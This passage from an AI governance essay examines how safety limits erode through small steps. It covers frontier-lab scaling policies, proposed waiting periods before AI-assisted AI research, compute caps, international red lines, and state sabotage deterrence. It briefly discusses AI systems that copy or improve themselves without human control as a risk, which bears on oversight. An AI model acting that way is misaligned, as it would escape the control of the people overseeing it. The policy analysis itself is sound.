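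That exception still matters because it uses other companies as the baseline. If two companies each allow themselves to go as far as the other has gone, a small step by either one loosens the limit for both, even if neither intends this. OpenAI attached conditions, including that it publicly acknowledge the adjustment, which would at least make the loosening visible.

Anthropic's policy has moved further from fixed thresholds. The old version tied each level of capability to particular safeguards and committed the company to pausing development, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic (2026) replaced that version in February, presenting the change as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely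 on arguments it found reasonable. He still thought it better to withdraw a promise openly than to break it quietly later.

This seems right, though it is a low standard. A company that wrote its thresholds in 2023 was guessing about models nobody had seen, so some of those thresholds were bound to be wrong. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) had a changelog back to the first version, so a reader can compare each revision with the original and with the one before. Without a changelog, a series of small edits is hard to follow for the same reason that a series of small encroachments is.

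A company under commercial pressure has the strongest motive to loosen a safety limit when its models are close to reaching it, but that is also when it knows the most about what the limit should be. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework just as its models were getting close to the existing limits. The company's stated plan was to extend the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training, and in late September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Because such a rule would apply to every frontier run, a developer could not avoid it by keeping each improvement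 below a capability threshold, although someone must still decide which runs are "frontier."

SB 53 makes it somewhat easier for outsiders to see when a large developer loosens its limits. The developer can still loosen them, but it must publish any material change to its framework within 30 days and explain the reason.

### How much stronger is "significantly" stronger?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a different kind of rule in November 2026. Companies already use AI models to help build better ones, and Amodei fears that this process could run out of control. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists a speed limit on the process among five principles for legislation. According to a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), a company could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to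 improve the capabilities of later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified government agency could lengthen the wait.

The proposal does not define "significantly" or specify which model the new one should be compared with. If each model only had to be similar to the last, a company could improve its research tools indefinitely without ever waiting. It wouldn't have to plan this, because companies already release frequent updates.

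annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a better baseline for a similar rule. A new model would be covered if it were substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. The table shows the difference with invented scores, assuming that "substantially" means at least 10 points, that the starting model scored 100 and has already waited, and that each wait ends before the next model arrives.

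| New model's score | Compared with the previous model | Compared with the last model to complete a wait | Every model that advances the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | No wait | No wait | Waits |
| 112 | No wait | Waits | Waits |
| 118 | No wait | No wait | Waits |
| 124 | No wait | Waits | Waits |

Under the middle rule, a company can never use a model 10 or more points ahead of one that has been through the waiting period. The rule also becomes stricter as releases speed up. If the model scoring 118 arrived while the one scoring 112 was still waiting, it would be compared with the original model, which scored 100, and would have to wait too.

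Anthropic's own pledge resembles the last column. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the company's promise not to use "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" in capabilities research for 14 days after training. The pledge omits the word "significantly", so it covers more models than the proposed law would, but for a much shorter time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the short wait to commercial pressure and reports that Anthropic may lengthen it.

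The rule also needs to define when the wait starts, since developers save many versions of a model during training and may keep training it after they start using it. Under annawang's preferred design, the developer files a short digital fingerprint of each version with an auditor, and nobody may use that version except for safety testing until a set number of days has passed. To deter deliberate slicing, a developer that wrongly claimed a model was exempt would face a penalty. The choice of baseline addresses both slicing and ordinary progress.

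A rule that measured a model's age could do without the word "significantly". *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes a lag under which a company may do AI research only with models that are, say, three months old, or no more capable than the ones it had three months ago. Small steps don't help a company get around this rule, because each improvement has to wait as long as any other. The same post describes a freeze, which bars models above a fixed level of capability from AI research. A freeze would be a much stronger limit than a lag, because the permitted level wouldn't rise with time, but it would also bring back every argument about how to measure capability.

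Even a rule that covers every step may not slow progress much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. During the wait, companies continue their research with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Gradual progress therefore weakens the rule even when nobody escapes it, because a company gives up less by waiting when the improvement is small.

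Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, gets similar results for a wait of 60 to 90 days, which he estimates would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The two sets of estimates are not independent, since both come from the same group's modeling. He also assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, which he admits is generous. A law that covered only "significantly" stronger models would presumably achieve less.

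*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) would instead cap capabilities research at a small share of each company's computing power. Companies would disclose how they divide that power, and an auditor would check. In the paper's example, the share falls from 64 percent to 19 percent. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion," in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Companies couldn't get around this cap through small improvements in models, because it doesn't depend on what any model can do. But the baseline can still move, because the cap is a share. If a company doubles its total computing power, 15 percent allows twice as much research. The auditor would also have to decide which research improves capabilities and which improves safety, and some does both.

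Häggström thinks the whole approach is far too timid and that companies need to stop. No definition of "significantly" would settle this disagreement, because it is about how large the danger is.

### International red lines

A national rule applies only to companies within that government's reach. In September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable" limits, with strong enforcement. They left the choice of limits to governments but gave examples, such as keeping AI out of the command of nuclear weapons and preventing systems from copying themselves without human control.

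These examples differ in how well they would stand up to small steps. A ban on giving an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons has a conspicuous boundary, much like Schelling's ban on any nuclear use. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But human control could still weaken gradually without formally breaking the rule. An officer who has three minutes to approve a computer's recommendation, and has never seen the computer proved wrong, formally makes the decision but may exercise little judgment.

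Self-improvement has no such boundary. In a 2024 statement issued after a meeting in Beijing, Chinese and Western scientists proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. But that assistance can shrink a little at a time, from writing the code to reviewing it to approving a summary of it. Amodei similarly calls self-improvement a broad spectrum of activities, one end of which has been routine at AI companies for years. Banning the whole spectrum would outlaw common practice, but if a treaty banned only the far end, every government would remain free to approach it.

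Negotiators could still choose a point in between. States observe many arbitrary limits, and an agreed limit gives each state something definite to complain about if another crosses it. But this kind of limit requires inspections, because no government can see from outside a data center how much of the research inside is done by people. Negotiators would also have to settle who decides whether a violation has occurred and what happens next, which the call leaves open. Its proposal for verification and enforcement was an aim, and governments had yet to create the institutions to carry it out.

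Amodei welcomes a smaller step, the White House's move in September 2026 to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline sets no limit, but it might help two governments find out whether an incident was an accident, which is often what a defender needs to know first about a probe. Lifland thinks much more is necessary. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is far too short for the United States to do that alone.

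### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

States might also try to enforce limits on each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe "mutual assured AI malfunction," a name modeled on mutual assured destruction. A state that alone possessed superintelligence might be able to dominate every other state, so its rivals would rather sabotage the project than let it finish. If each state expects sabotage, none should attempt such a project. The paper describes escalating responses, from spying and covert sabotage to physical attacks on data centers.

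The finished system would be a fait accompli in this report's terms, and sabotage is meant to deter a state from completing it. Rivals measure progress inside another country's laboratories, mostly through espionage. Each state chooses its own baseline and judges for itself whether a rival has crossed the threshold.

Critics doubt that the moment to act would ever be clear. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), contrast AI with nuclear weapons, whose use nobody could mistake. AI development is continuous, so a rival would see a series of somewhat better models. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a line close to superintelligence would be hard to observe and might come too late, so states would need to draw an earlier one. An earlier line is safer but harder to defend, because a government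 would have to risk conflict over a project that still looked like ordinary industry.

Hendrycks and his coauthors draw a line at what concerns them most, an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves rather than merely assist with it. In a reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defend the idea largely by comparing it with the alternatives. This is a reasonable way to judge an imperfect policy, but it doesn't make the line easier to see. When METR estimated the pace of progress at Anthropic, it had access to the company and still could not say whether progress was running at 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge with less information.

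In Maass's model, a defender weighs what it would lose by retaliating against the loss it can prevent. This suggests a better argument for the scheme than an appeal to clear lines. A state loses far less by covert sabotage than by war, so it might use sabotage against a step it would never fight over. Suppose it loses 1 unit by using sabotage, which has only a one in ten chance of working. Sabotage is still worthwhile against any loss greater than 10, whereas retaliation in the ten-slice example was worthwhile only against a loss greater than about 17. A state that loses so little by responding doesn't need to identify the decisive moment, because it can interfere at many points.

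But a government could also use easy forms of sabotage to damage its rival's AI projects a little at a time, denying responsibility and keeping each act too small to be worth a war. The state with the leading AI project would then become the defender, and would have to decide which failed training runs were accidents and which called for a response.
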